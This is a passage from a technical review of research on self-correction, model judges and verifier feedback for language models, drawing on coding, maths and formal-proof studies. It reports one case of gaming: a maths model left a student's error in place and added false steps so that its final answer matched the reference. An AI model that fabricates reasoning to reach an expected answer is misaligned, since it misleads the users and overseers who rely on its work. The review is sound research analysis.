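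One round reduced the gap from 7.8 points to 0.9 and raised the judge's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. But 91.6% of the steps were sound, so a judge that approved everything would have achieved that score without catching any errors. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing scores 50%, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

The published figures imply that the share of sound steps the judge rejected (r in the formula) fell from about 16% to 8%, while the share of unsound steps it caught (d) stayed at about a fifth. That would make the judge safer to use in a correction loop, since it would send fewer right answers back for revision, but it would still miss about four out of five errors.

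The final check is worth running. On a set of logic problems, the correction left the gap at 4.8 points and slightly lowered accuracy, so the procedure reverted to the original grades. Murugaboopathy and colleagues can't yet tell in advance whether a judge is merely too strict or lacks the skill for the task.

### Tests that agents choose for themselves

An agent's own tests can pass even when its repair is wrong. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave three coding agents 200 repair tasks from SWE-bench and compared the agents' own test results with the official ones.

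In most failed repairs where the agent had run tests after editing the code, at least one of those runs had passed. This happened in 65 of 80 cases (81.2%) for Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in all 52 cases for Codex, using GPT-5.2. An agent that treated a pass as proof of success would have been wrong about most of these failures.

At least one passing test run is an easy criterion to meet, because the pass could come from an old test unrelated to the bug. The pass rate across individual runs is not much more informative. Codex's test runs passed 51.7% of the time on tasks it solved and 55.6% on tasks it failed. For Claude Code, the figures were 48.6% and 40.7%.

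The 81.2% is uncertain for two reasons. Lin and colleagues list 84 failures for Claude Code in this analysis, but the success rates they report allow at most 69. Some repairs counted as failures may also have been correct, since OpenAI's audit found that SWE-bench's official tests reject some correct solutions.

The third agent, OpenCode, used the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and had a different problem. Its test runs often gave it no verdict to act on. On the tasks it failed, roughly 70% of its test runs gave no clear result, and about a fifth reported a failing test. It ran tests in 90 of its failed repairs, but got a passing run in only 10 of them.

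Lin and colleagues also told the agents not to run tests and left out the software that the tests needed. The success rates of Claude Code and Codex fell by an average of 1.25 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Across all three agents, 29 repairs succeeded only with test runs and 24 only without them. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from testing. It suggests that tests help more when the expected results come from the user or from a specification that the agent didn't write.

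### Where no formal check exists

Many requests have no formal check, such as those for a clear explanation or a sensible response to a patient's records. A model judge can at least read the whole output and compare it with the request. It can also detect problems that a test of the final result would miss.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) gives an example in which two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Both produced a faster query. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new query. The other made a new database and never checked that the results matched on the real one. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the missing check from the records of the agents' work.

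Their method makes three changes to an ordinary model judge:

- **Finer scores.** The judge rates an attempt on a 20-point scale, and the system averages the possible scores according to the probability that the model gives each one. If the model gives 14 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%, the score is 14.4. An ordinary judge would report 14, and might give the same score to a slightly worse attempt.
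- **Repeated checks.** The system averages several ratings of the same attempt.
- **Separate criteria.** The judge rates different aspects of the attempt one at a time.

Kwok and colleagues tested the judge on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. Finer scores raised the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the successful attempt from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeated checks raised this share from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for each criterion alone. Guessing would score 50%, so the judge is useful, but it is still wrong about more than one pair in five.

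The method also worked outside programming. It picked the better of two robot attempts 87.4% of the time, and using it to choose among attempts at medical-record tasks gave a 73.3% success rate. On the command-line benchmark, choosing with the judge solved 86.5% of the tasks. A perfect selector could have reached 98.9%, though that figure is based on attempts from every system on the benchmark's leaderboard.

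These results are about choosing between attempts, which is easier than judging whether a single attempt is correct. The system always picks one, even if every attempt is wrong. Using the same judge in a correction loop requires choosing a passing score, which sets r and d. A higher passing score catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones.

Before relying on a judge, a team can estimate how often it rejects good outputs and how often it approves bad ones. The team could run the judge on 50 outputs that users accepted and 50 that they rejected, and count the two kinds of error separately. If the judge rejects many of the accepted outputs, resampling is safer than revision. If it approves most of the rejected ones, a person still needs to check the outputs it approves. An ordinary program should replace the judge for any requirement it can check, such as a word limit or a budget.

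## Locating the error

A bare verdict of "fail" leaves a model to work out which part of its answer to change. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, argued that self-correction fails at this step, and they tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into three tasks: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the first error and correcting it.

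### Fixing a mistake without having to find it

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step answers by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle. For four kinds of puzzle, at least three people read each answer one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, since later steps might depend on it. These readers had no specialist knowledge, but they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the answers to the fifth kind, which involved closing brackets in the right order.

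A model's final answer can be right even when one of its steps is wrong. In one example, a model sorting the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, but its final answer contained all four words in the right order.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step in each answer or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

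To test correction separately, the researchers supplied the location themselves and used a method called backtracking:

1. The system deletes the first wrong step and everything after it.
2. PaLM 2 writes that step again, with more randomness than before. It gets up to eight tries to produce something different.
3. PaLM 2 completes the answer from there.

For comparison, they also backtracked from randomly chosen locations.

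| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

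Giving the model the error's true location clearly helped, but on four of the five tasks a random location produced about half that gain or more. Much of the benefit therefore came from simply trying again. On every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location.

Here too, whether correction helps depends on the model's initial accuracy. On the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that backtracking would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%, but this estimate is rough because it relies on a 6.7% loss among initially correct answers, which is only 3 out of 45.

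They also simulated less reliable locators. On most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. A small model they trained to find mistakes was right only 6–38% of the time on kinds of puzzle it hadn't seen in training. It was more accurate than the much larger PaLM 2, which was simply asked to find the mistakes, on four of the five tasks, but it wasn't accurate enough for backtracking.

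Backtracking removes the bad step, and the model continues as if it were answering for the first time, with no signal that it made a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that removing a mistake helps, but it doesn't test whether a model can act on a message such as "step 4 is wrong".

### Finding the first wrong step in mathematics

Two years later, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether a model can find the first wrong step if it also sees a correct solution. They used 1,002 incorrect solutions to school maths problems and 2,077 to harder ones. These are the results for four of their six models on the harder problems, where random guessing scores 9.5%:

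| Model | Problem and wrong solution only | With a reference solution | With a matched correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

A matched correction is a reference solution that the model has rewritten to follow the student's method. This helps because the student's solution and the original reference may be hard to compare directly. In one example, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference took three steps and used no unknown.

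Qwen2.5-72B-Math was good at solving the problems but poor at finding mistakes in students' solutions. When it wrote a matched correction, it often left the student's mistake in place and added false steps later so that the final answer matched the reference. A correction loop that reveals the expected answer could lead a model to do the same.

Across the six models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the mistake in a solution to it. When the mistake was a misunderstanding of the question, the models tended to place it much later than it occurred. All six models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

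### Steps that a model can return to

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model write its answer one step at a time. The prompt describes each step as "one observation, calculation, or deduction". If the final answer is wrong, their system numbers the steps and prompts the same model to identify the first wrong one. It keeps the steps before that one and has the model continue from there.

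One of their examples is about particles that decay on the way to a detector. A third of the particles arrive if their Lorentz factor, a measure of how much their speed slows their decay, is 20. The task is to find the factor that would let two thirds arrive.

The model's reasoning went wrong at step 6, where it set up an inequality backwards, and at step 10 it chose a factor of about 40. When asked for the first mistake, it named step 10. The system kept steps 1–9, which still contained the bad inequality, and the model reached the same wrong answer. On the next attempt it named step 6. The system kept only steps 1–5, and this time the model used the correct decay law:

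- The share that arrives is e^(−k/γ), where γ is the Lorentz factor and k is a constant.
- If γ = 20 gives 1/3, then k = 20 × ln 3.
- For 2/3 to arrive, γ = 20 × ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 54.

Samanta and colleagues compared reasoning in separate steps with ordinary continuous reasoning, in which the model has to quote the passage where it went wrong. The part the system kept was free of mistakes in 60–80% of cases with separate steps and 30–45% with continuous reasoning. Restarting from a part without mistakes made a correct answer two to four times as likely. However, the overall difference in correct answers was only about 5 percentage points, which implies that most single attempts failed even when the kept part had no mistakes.

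These comparisons have some weaknesses. The reference locations came from three other models, which all agreed in only 51% of cases. Continuous reasoning was also at a disadvantage because the system had to find the quoted passage by exact matching, and a small misquotation made it start over.

Part of the improvement came before any correction. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, GPT-OSS-20B scored 21% with continuous reasoning and 61% when it wrote one step at a time. Correction by backtracking then raised the score to 72%. The step format therefore accounts for 40 of the 51 points, though some of those 40 may be due to length, since the continuous solutions had a stricter limit.

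The 72% also depends on an outside verifier that flagged wrong answers. The main results don't include a comparison with fresh attempts that use the same step format and verifier, so they don't show how much locating the mistake helped beyond trying again. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work through "structured resampling".

When the model judged its own answers, correction turned 10.9% of the right ones wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones. A useful warning sign was that the model labeled its answer wrong but then couldn't find a wrong step. In runs that ended this way, 51.3% of the initially right answers had become wrong. Samanta and colleagues' final system reverts to the original answer in these cases.

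### Where a check fails and where the fault is

The particle example shows that the step where an error becomes visible may not be the step that caused it. The same thing happens in programs. This Python function should convert vote counts into percentages:

```python
1  def percentages(votes):
2      total = sum(votes[1:])
3      shares = []
4      for v in votes:
5          shares.append(100 * v / total)
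6      assert round(sum(shares)) == 100
7      return shares
```

For the votes [20, 30, 50], Python stops at line 6 and reports that the assertion failed. The shares are 25, 37.5 and 62.5, which add up to 125. Line 6 is the failure site, but it is correct. The fault is in line 2, where "votes[1:]" leaves out the first candidate and makes the total 80 instead of 100.

A model that focuses on line 6 might subtract the extra 25 points from the last share. The shares would then be 25, 37.5 and 37.5, which pass the assertion because they add up to 100 but are wrong. Changing line 2 to "total = sum(votes)" gives the correct shares of 20, 30 and 50.

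One way to find the fault is to work backwards from the failed condition. The sum in line 6 depends on the shares from line 5, which depend on the total from line 2. A concrete input makes it easy to see that 80 is the wrong total for those votes.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out a similar problem with checkers that read an answer from start to finish: the first part they reject may only be where an earlier error becomes visible. Feedback should therefore describe a line number from a failed check only as the place where the check failed, unless other evidence shows that the error is there too.

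### Cascading errors

An early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, give an example about a woman called Mary, who had 100 clients on the first day and 50 more than that on the second. The total over three days was 500, and the question is how many she had on the third. A model answered:

1. Clients on day 1 = 100
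2. Clients on day 2 = 150
3. Clients on day 3 = 500
4. 100 + 150 + 500 = 500
5. There are 500 clients on day 3

A program that checks only the arithmetic would reject step 4. If the model corrected the sum to 750, it would contradict the question and still have the wrong number for day 3. The error is in step 3, where the model used the total as the number for day 3. Correcting that step gives 500 − 100 − 150 = 250 for day 3.

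The first error is usually worth fixing before the others because later errors may disappear once it is gone. For example, a missing bracket can make a compiler report errors in several lines that are fine. This doesn't apply to independent errors, such as bugs in two functions that don't use each other.

"First" here means the earliest error in the reasoning, which may not be the first in the checker's report. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt with a helpful test for finding it, which is to look for the first step the model can't justify from the problem and the earlier verified steps alone. Mary's step 3 fails this test because nothing in the question gives 500 as the number for the third day.

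Wu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate how likely each step is to lead to the right answer. Their system finds the first step with a low estimate and has the model that wrote the answer revise it from there. With GPT-4o, this scored an average of 94.1% on eight sets of maths problems, compared with 91.7% for choosing the best of ten separate attempts, and it used 77.8% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

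### What a suspected line adds to test results

FLARE, a program-repair system (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), gives the model a suspected line as well as the test results. A small separate model chooses the line. It uses each name, operator and keyword in the program, along with the original model's confidence when writing it, since models tend to be less confident when they write faulty code. The line with the most suspicious item is ranked first.

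The original model then receives the task, its program, the test results and the suspected line, and writes a complete new version. It can change other lines too. This repeats for up to five rounds. Each round produces either one revision or ten, with each of the ten based on a different suspected line.

Yao and colleagues tested what happened when they removed either kind of feedback from the prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini on two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench:

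| Feedback in the prompt | LiveCodeBench, one revision | LiveCodeBench, ten revisions | BigCodeBench, one revision | BigCodeBench, ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 50.29% | 58.29% | 53.77% | 59.47% |
| Suspected line only | 50.86% | 55.43% | 50.35% | 58.42% |
| Both | 54.86% | 65.14% | 58.51% | 69.65% |

With one revision per round, removing the suspected line lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 54.86% to 50.29%, and removing the test results lowered it to 50.86%. LiveCodeBench had only 175 tasks, so these differences amount to eight and seven tasks. The results for BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks, are more convincing. Removing the suspected line lowered that score by about 54 tasks, and removing the test results lowered it by about 93.

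Both kinds of feedback seem to help, and neither replaces the other. In the vote example, the test result would show that the percentages add up to 125, and the suspected line would point the model to line 2. The system used the tests to decide when to stop, even when the prompt left out their results.

The larger gains with ten revisions are harder to interpret, because ten suspected lines also give the model ten different prompts. That variety may have helped even when most of the lines were wrong.

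Yao and colleagues marked the first faulty line in each of 100 failed programs. FLARE ranked that line as the most suspect in 67 of them, while a language model asked directly found it in 51. FLARE needs the original model's confidence in each token, which some commercial services don't provide.

Of 418 examined programs that were still wrong at the end, there were 253 (61%) in which FLARE had found a useful place to edit but the model couldn't work out the change. One task was about buying products when k units of a product cost k² times its base price P. The first unit costs P, the second adds 3P and the third adds 5P, so a good program compares the cost of the next unit of each product. The model searched for a target number of units instead. No single line was at fault, because the program needed a different method.

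### When the right location isn't enough

Faults are much harder to locate in large software projects. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that made Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, ignore the user's number formats when saving a table as HTML. Agentless, an existing repair system, chose two parts of the code that dealt with HTML, but neither was the cause. The function that writes the table was missing two set-up steps. A fault like this is especially hard to locate because the problem is missing code rather than an incorrect line.

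RGFL improves on Agentless by having a model explain what each file and function does before it ranks them. RGFL chose exactly the right functions, classes and variables for 69% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 36%. Successful repairs rose much less, from 258 to 291.

Sepidband and colleagues then took the 209 tasks that RGFL had failed and replaced its wrong locations with the correct ones:

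| Correct locations supplied | Tasks where RGFL had this location wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 28 | 14 (50%) |
| Files and functions, classes or variables | 111 | 29 (26%) |
| Files, functions, classes or variables, and lines | 175 | 33 (19%) |

The groups overlap, so the repairs can't be added together. In the last group, 142 of the 175 tasks still failed when every correct location was supplied. In another 21 tasks, RGFL found all the correct locations by itself but still produced a bad repair.

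These results don't contradict FLARE's. The 209 tasks were left over after the system had tried 40 repairs for each, so they were unusually hard. Some may also have had faulty tests, given what OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark. The "correct" location was wherever the project's developers had made their change, but a repair elsewhere might also have worked.

A precise location can even make a repair less likely to succeed. Sepidband and colleagues retried 70 tasks that had failed when the model was given the correct functions. This time they supplied only the correct files, and nine tasks succeeded. One of the nine required adding a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Given the whole file, the model followed the pattern of the surrounding code and included an option called "alias". When the prompt emphasised particular parts of the file, the model omitted that option.

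Some of the nine might have succeeded on any second attempt, and Sepidband and colleagues don't report a plain rerun for comparison. Still, it seems sensible to mark the suspected location of the error and leave the surrounding code visible, as FLARE does.

### Making outputs easier to localise

The simplest change is to ask for numbered steps, each a complete calculation or deduction. The model can then cite a step by number instead of quoting it, and the system can determine what to keep. Asking for the steps from the start works better than dividing up a finished answer, because sentences often don't match the steps of an argument.

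Checking an answer in very small steps makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good steps and its mistakes are independent, a correct ten-step answer has a 40% chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tyen and colleagues found in experiments that more detailed checking made models more likely to report mistakes in answers that had none.

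Small functions with contracts also narrow the search. A broken precondition usually means the fault is in the calling code, while a broken postcondition usually means it is inside the function. In the vote example, a separate function could compute the total, with the postcondition that its result equals the sum of all the votes. That check would fail before the program calculated any percentages, leaving only one line to inspect.

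Lemmas do the same job in proofs. A lemma is a smaller theorem that the main proof uses, and a proof assistant can check each one separately. In Lean, the model can write the lemmas first with "sorry" in place of their proofs and check that the main result follows from them. It can then prove the lemmas one at a time without changing proofs that already pass. If it keeps failing on a lemma, the lemma may be false, and the model should reconsider how it divided the problem.

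## Explaining the failure

Even when the faulty line has been located, a model can fail to identify what is wrong with it, as in many of FLARE's failed repairs. Besides the location, a feedback message can include the requirement that the output violated, an input that exposes the violation, a comparison of the actual and expected results, and the direction in which to change the output.

### One message in stages

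Suppose a shop charges £4 for shipping unless the total after any discount is at least £50. A model writes this function:

```python
1  def amount_due(price, discount):
2      total = price - discount
3      if price >= 50:
4          return total
5      return total + 4
```

The fault is in line 3, which compares the price with 50 instead of the total. Here is a message about it, built up one part at a time:

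| Part added | Text | What the model could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The function fails." | Anything, including rewriting the correct lines |
| Location | "Check line 3." | It might change >= to > |
| Requirement | "Shipping costs £4 unless the total after any discount is at least £50." | It might believe that the code already does this |
| Counterexample | "Try a price of 55 and a discount of 10." | It has to work out both results itself |
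| Actual and expected results | "The function returned 45 and should return 49." | It has to work out why the results differ |
| Direction | "Line 3 gives free shipping to too many orders." | Very little, if it reads the whole message |

The parts depend on each other. Without the requirement, a model could raise the threshold in line 3 from 50 to 60. The function would then return 49 for the order in the message, and fewer orders would ship free, as the message specified. But a £65 order with a £20 discount would still ship free, and a £55 order with no discount would now cost £4 too much. The requirement alone may not help, because it was in the original request and the model has already misapplied it.

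Few verifiers can supply every part of an explanation. A test runner has the input, the actual result and the expected result that somebody wrote into the test. A program verifier can identify the broken clause and sometimes finds a counterexample, but there may be no single expected result, because a contract can allow several. Determining the direction of change usually takes some judgement, although Spec-Harness does this for specifications by scoring weakness and strictness separately.

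### Four messages about a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers tested some of these parts separately, using the formal requirements that VERIMED had produced for a dialysis machine. They prepared 65 questions about which actions are mandatory when the machine is in a given state. For example, if the dialysis fluid reaches 43°C during start-up, the machine must disconnect the filter from the fluid, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm. For 21 of the questions, the right answer is that no action is mandatory.

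Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered by marking each possible action true or false, and an SMT solver checked the answer against the requirements. After a rejection, the model had up to five more tries. The four versions of the experiment differed only in what the model received after a rejection:

| Feedback | Right at first | Right at the end | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 36 (55.4%) | 4 of 33 |
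| A bare rejection | 35 | 38 (58.5%) | 3 of 30 |
| The violated requirements | 30 | 52 (80.0%) | 22 of 35 |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 30 | 64 (98.5%) | 34 of 35 |

Hall and Eiers give only percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them. The only mismatch is the repair rate for the third version, which they report as 59.4%, although 22 of 35 is 62.9%.

The first attempts used the same prompt in all four versions, yet the number of right answers ranged from 30 to 35. The two-question difference between no feedback and a bare rejection is therefore well within this random variation. The other two gains are much larger. The prompt already contained the relevant requirements, so the only new information in the third version was which ones the model had broken, and that was enough for it to correct most of its wrong answers.

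The first two versions were weak baselines, though. Hall and Eiers set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0. At that setting, a model is unlikely to change its answer without new information. More varied attempts might have solved more of the questions.

### How much the counterexample gives away

The solver looks for a machine state that fits the question and all the requirements but conflicts with the model's answer. Suppose the model answers that fluid at 43°C requires bypass mode and an alarm, but leaves out disconnecting the filter. Every state that meets the requirements at that temperature has the filter disconnected, so the counterexample must also show it disconnected. The message also has a section listing conflicts with the previous answer. Since each action is either true or false, the model can correct its answer by flipping the conflicting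 value, whether or not it understands the requirement.

The same reasoning applies if the model leaves out several mandatory actions, because one counterexample will contain them all. The solver could have answered the questions without the model by testing whether each action could be absent. The increase from 52 to 64 correct answers therefore shows that the model can use a message that nearly contains the answer. This is a good result for someone who wants correct answers about this machine, but it probably overstates how much a counterexample helps with a program. The order with a price of 55, for example, shows that amount_due is wrong but doesn't supply the new line 3.

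The solver that produced the counterexamples also marked the answers. If VERIMED had translated a requirement wrongly, the counterexample would have pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and the experiment would have counted that answer as right.

### A counterexample the model can read

Counterexamples written in the solver's internal terms are much less useful. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) describes this problem for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. In one example, a proof about a function that finds the largest number in a list failed, and Verus reported only that an invariant did not hold at the end of the loop body.

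That message came from a 7,083-line query to the Z3 solver. When Yang and colleagues ran the query, Z3 returned "unknown" and produced a 3,130-line log. They searched the log by hand and found a list of 1,681 numbers, most of them with no value, and a loop counter of 537. They also found a huge number attached to the name Poly!val!31, which they eventually traced to an element of the list. They report that Verus's developers have decided to stop supporting counterexamples because the values can mislead people.

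ExVerus, their repair system, avoids the big query. A language model writes a short query about the failed condition alone, using the program's own variable names and simplifying where it can. For this function it assumed a list of only two numbers, and the solver returned:

nums = [−1, −1], i = 1, max = 0

The problem is now easy to see, since the running maximum is 0 and both numbers are −1, but it has two possible explanations. If the function starts its maximum at 0, the program does reach this state, and the code is wrong. If the function starts from the first element, the program never reaches this state, and the proof failed because the invariant was too weak to rule it out.

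The formal definition covers both cases. A failed check has the form A ⇒ C, where A is what the verifier may assume and C is what it must prove. A counterexample is a program state σ for which:

A(σ) ∧ ¬C(σ)

For a loop, A is the condition that the invariant holds before a pass, and C is the condition that it still holds afterwards. A revised proof, which replaces A and C with A′ and C′, blocks the counterexample if A′(σ) ∧ ¬C′(σ) is false.

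A loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n by increasing i by 1 and then adding i to the sum on each pass. A model might propose the invariant sum ≤ n(n + 1)/2, which is true throughout any real run. The state n = 2, i = 1, sum = 3 satisfies this invariant, because 3 ≤ 3, but after one more pass i is 2 and the sum is 5, which violates it. The program is correct, and a real run never reaches the first state, because the sum is 1 when i is 1. The stronger invariant sum = i(i + 1)/2 rules out the counterexample by excluding that state.

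### Checking the counterexample

The language model may write the short query badly, in which case the solver's answer has nothing to do with the real failure. ExVerus therefore checks counterexamples to loop invariants before using them:

1. It copies the body of the loop into a separate function.
2. It turns the invariants into assertions, placed before and after the body.
3. It inserts the counterexample's values at the beginning and runs Verus.

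If the original error was that a pass of the loop breaks the invariant, the values must satisfy the first assertion and violate the second, as the state n = 2, i = 1, sum = 3 does. If the original error was that the invariant fails before the loop starts, the values must violate the first assertion. ExVerus has no such check for other kinds of error, so for those the model uses counterexamples that may be wrong.

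The model then judges whether the program can reach the states. If it can, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise it needs strengthening. ExVerus generates several candidate repairs and keeps the one that blocks the most validated counterexamples.

Yang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones. One repeatedly returned Verus's error messages to the model. The other added counterexamples and some expert advice on fixing proofs, but left out the validation and the specialised repair prompts. These are the shares of tasks solved on two of their benchmarks, with 146 and 68 tasks:

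| Benchmark and model | Error messages | Unvalidated counterexamples | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.3% | 64.4% | 71.9% |
| VerusBench, GPT-4o | 43.2% | 46.6% | 51.4% |
| VerusBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| HumanEval-Verus, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| HumanEval-Verus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 41.2% |

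Adding unvalidated counterexamples helped a little or not at all. On a set of 28 harder tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved one fewer task with them. The full system did better, most clearly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval-Verus, where it solved 28 tasks instead of 20. Some of that gain may come from having more repairs to choose from, because ExVerus prompts for five at a time. The comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of validation.

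The paper's main claim is that ExVerus solves 38% more tasks than AutoVerus, an earlier system. AutoVerus was built for an older version of Verus and performs worse on the current one, so the simple loop with error messages is the fairer comparison.

Another experiment used 187 proofs that each needed a change to a single invariant. With one attempt at each repair, ExVerus fixed 106 of them when it used ten counterexamples and 100 when it used one, so a single example provided most of the benefit. In the single-example version, 70.8% of the candidate repairs that blocked the counterexample passed verification, compared with 24.8% of those that didn't. A loop could therefore discard repairs that don't block the counterexample before prompting the model again.

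### What Lean's messages contain

Lean has a different way of explaining a failure. Here is an unfinished proof that if x is at least 5, then x is at least 3 and isn't 0:

```lean
theorem small (x : Nat) (h : 5 ≤ x) : 3 ≤ x ∧ x ≠ 0 := by
  constructor
  · omega
```

The command "constructor" splits the claim into its two halves, and "omega", which handles simple arithmetic, proves the first half. Lean then reports an unsolved goal, listing what the proof can use (the number x and the fact h that 5 ≤ x) and what remains to be proved (x ≠ 0).

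Suppose the model offers h as the proof. Lean reports a type mismatch because h has type 5 ≤ x and the expected type is x ≠ 0. In Lean, a statement is a type and its proofs are the values of that type, so the message means that the model gave a proof of 5 ≤ x where it needed a proof of x ≠ 0. The actual and expected types correspond to the 45 and 49 in the message about shipping. A second "omega" completes the proof.

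These messages are precise and use the names that the model chose. But an unsolved goal isn't a counterexample, and it may not even be true. If an earlier proof step led to a false goal, Lean will show that goal the same way it shows a true one, and the model could use up all its attempts trying to prove it.

*OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem prover that passes Lean's messages to the model as raw text, including syntax errors, unknown names, type mismatches and unsolved goals. Its designers chose not to sort the messages into categories because that would lose detail. Raw text works for Lean because its messages are already close to the model's own terms. It would be a poor choice for the 3,130-line log from Z3.

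### A hint taken from the true repair

A message can also explain how to approach a problem without giving facts about the particular failure. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this on 400 C and C++ programs that didn't compile. A language model read the developer's repair for each program and wrote a general strategy for that type of error. The strategy could not include file names, function names, line numbers or code. It might suggest checking whether an undefined name lacks a declaration or has one in the wrong place.

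A coding agent using a partly trained version of Qwen3-Coder-30B received the hint before its first attempt. It could see the compiler's errors with or without a hint.

| Approximate length of hint | Programs repaired, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| No hint | 178 (44.5%) |
| 60 words | 188 (47.0%) |
| 120 words | 198 (49.5%) |
| 180 words | 214 (53.5%) |
| 300 words | 193 (48.2%) |
| 500 words | 199 (49.8%) |

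The best hint added 36 repairs. The share of programs that compiled rose only from 88.8% to 92.2%, so most of the improvement was in repairing programs properly rather than just getting them to compile.

Li and colleagues conclude that longer hints distract the model. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 500-word hints did slightly better than the 300-word ones, and each type of hint had only one run, with some randomness in the answers. The longer hints also differed in content, so length may not be the cause.

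The scoring may favour the hints as well. A repair counted as correct if the program compiled and a model judge found that the repair did the same thing as the developer's. A hint drawn from the developer's repair makes the agent more likely to choose the same approach, and the judge sometimes rejects good alternatives. In a separate check of 400 patches, people disagreed with the judge on 40. In 16 of those, the judge had rejected a patch that people accepted, usually because the patch made an equivalent change in a different place or form.

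An ordinary correction loop can't produce these hints, because nobody has the true repair yet. But the experiment suggests that compiler errors leave out useful information, and a team could write general advice of this kind for errors it sees often.

### When the content made no difference

In an older study, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that the content of the feedback hardly mattered. They gave 100 graph-colouring problems to GPT-4. Each problem has 10 to 17 points, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to colour the points so that no two joined points match, using as few colours as possible. With feedback, GPT-4 could revise its answer up to 15 times.

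| Method | Problems solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A single answer | 16 |
| GPT-4 criticises its answers and decides when to stop | 1 |
| A sound checker says only that the answer is wrong | About 40 |
| A sound checker names the first error | About 40 |
| A sound checker lists every error | About 40 |
| GPT-4 writes the criticism and a sound checker decides when to stop | 40 |
| 15 separate answers, and a sound checker picks out a correct one | 40 |

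GPT-4's criticism was often false, yet it led to as many solutions as a complete and accurate list of errors. Generating fifteen separate answers with no criticism worked just as well. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came from having more attempts and a checker that could recognise a correct one.

GPT-4 did respond to the checker's messages. When a message correctly identified two joined points with the same colour, GPT-4 gave them different colours 94% of the time. When the researchers used false messages that reported an error in a correctly coloured pair, GPT-4 changed the pair's colouring 94% of the time too.

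One of the paper's examples helps explain why obeying the message didn't solve the problem. In a three-colour graph, points 9 and 11 are joined and both have colour 3. Each is also joined to points with colours 1 and 2, so recolouring either one creates another clash. One solution is to change point 6 from colour 2 to colour 1, which frees colour 2 for point 9. The message "points 9 and 11 are both colour 3" is true, precise and easy to read, but it doesn't mention point 6.

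### Model, task or design?

The graph-colouring results seem to contradict the dialysis-question results, where better messages raised the number of right answers from 38 to 64. There are at least three possible reasons.

Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, while Hall and Eiers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. A newer model might notice that recolouring point 9 causes another clash, or question a false complaint. The two studies can't show whether the difference in models affected the results, because no model took both tests.

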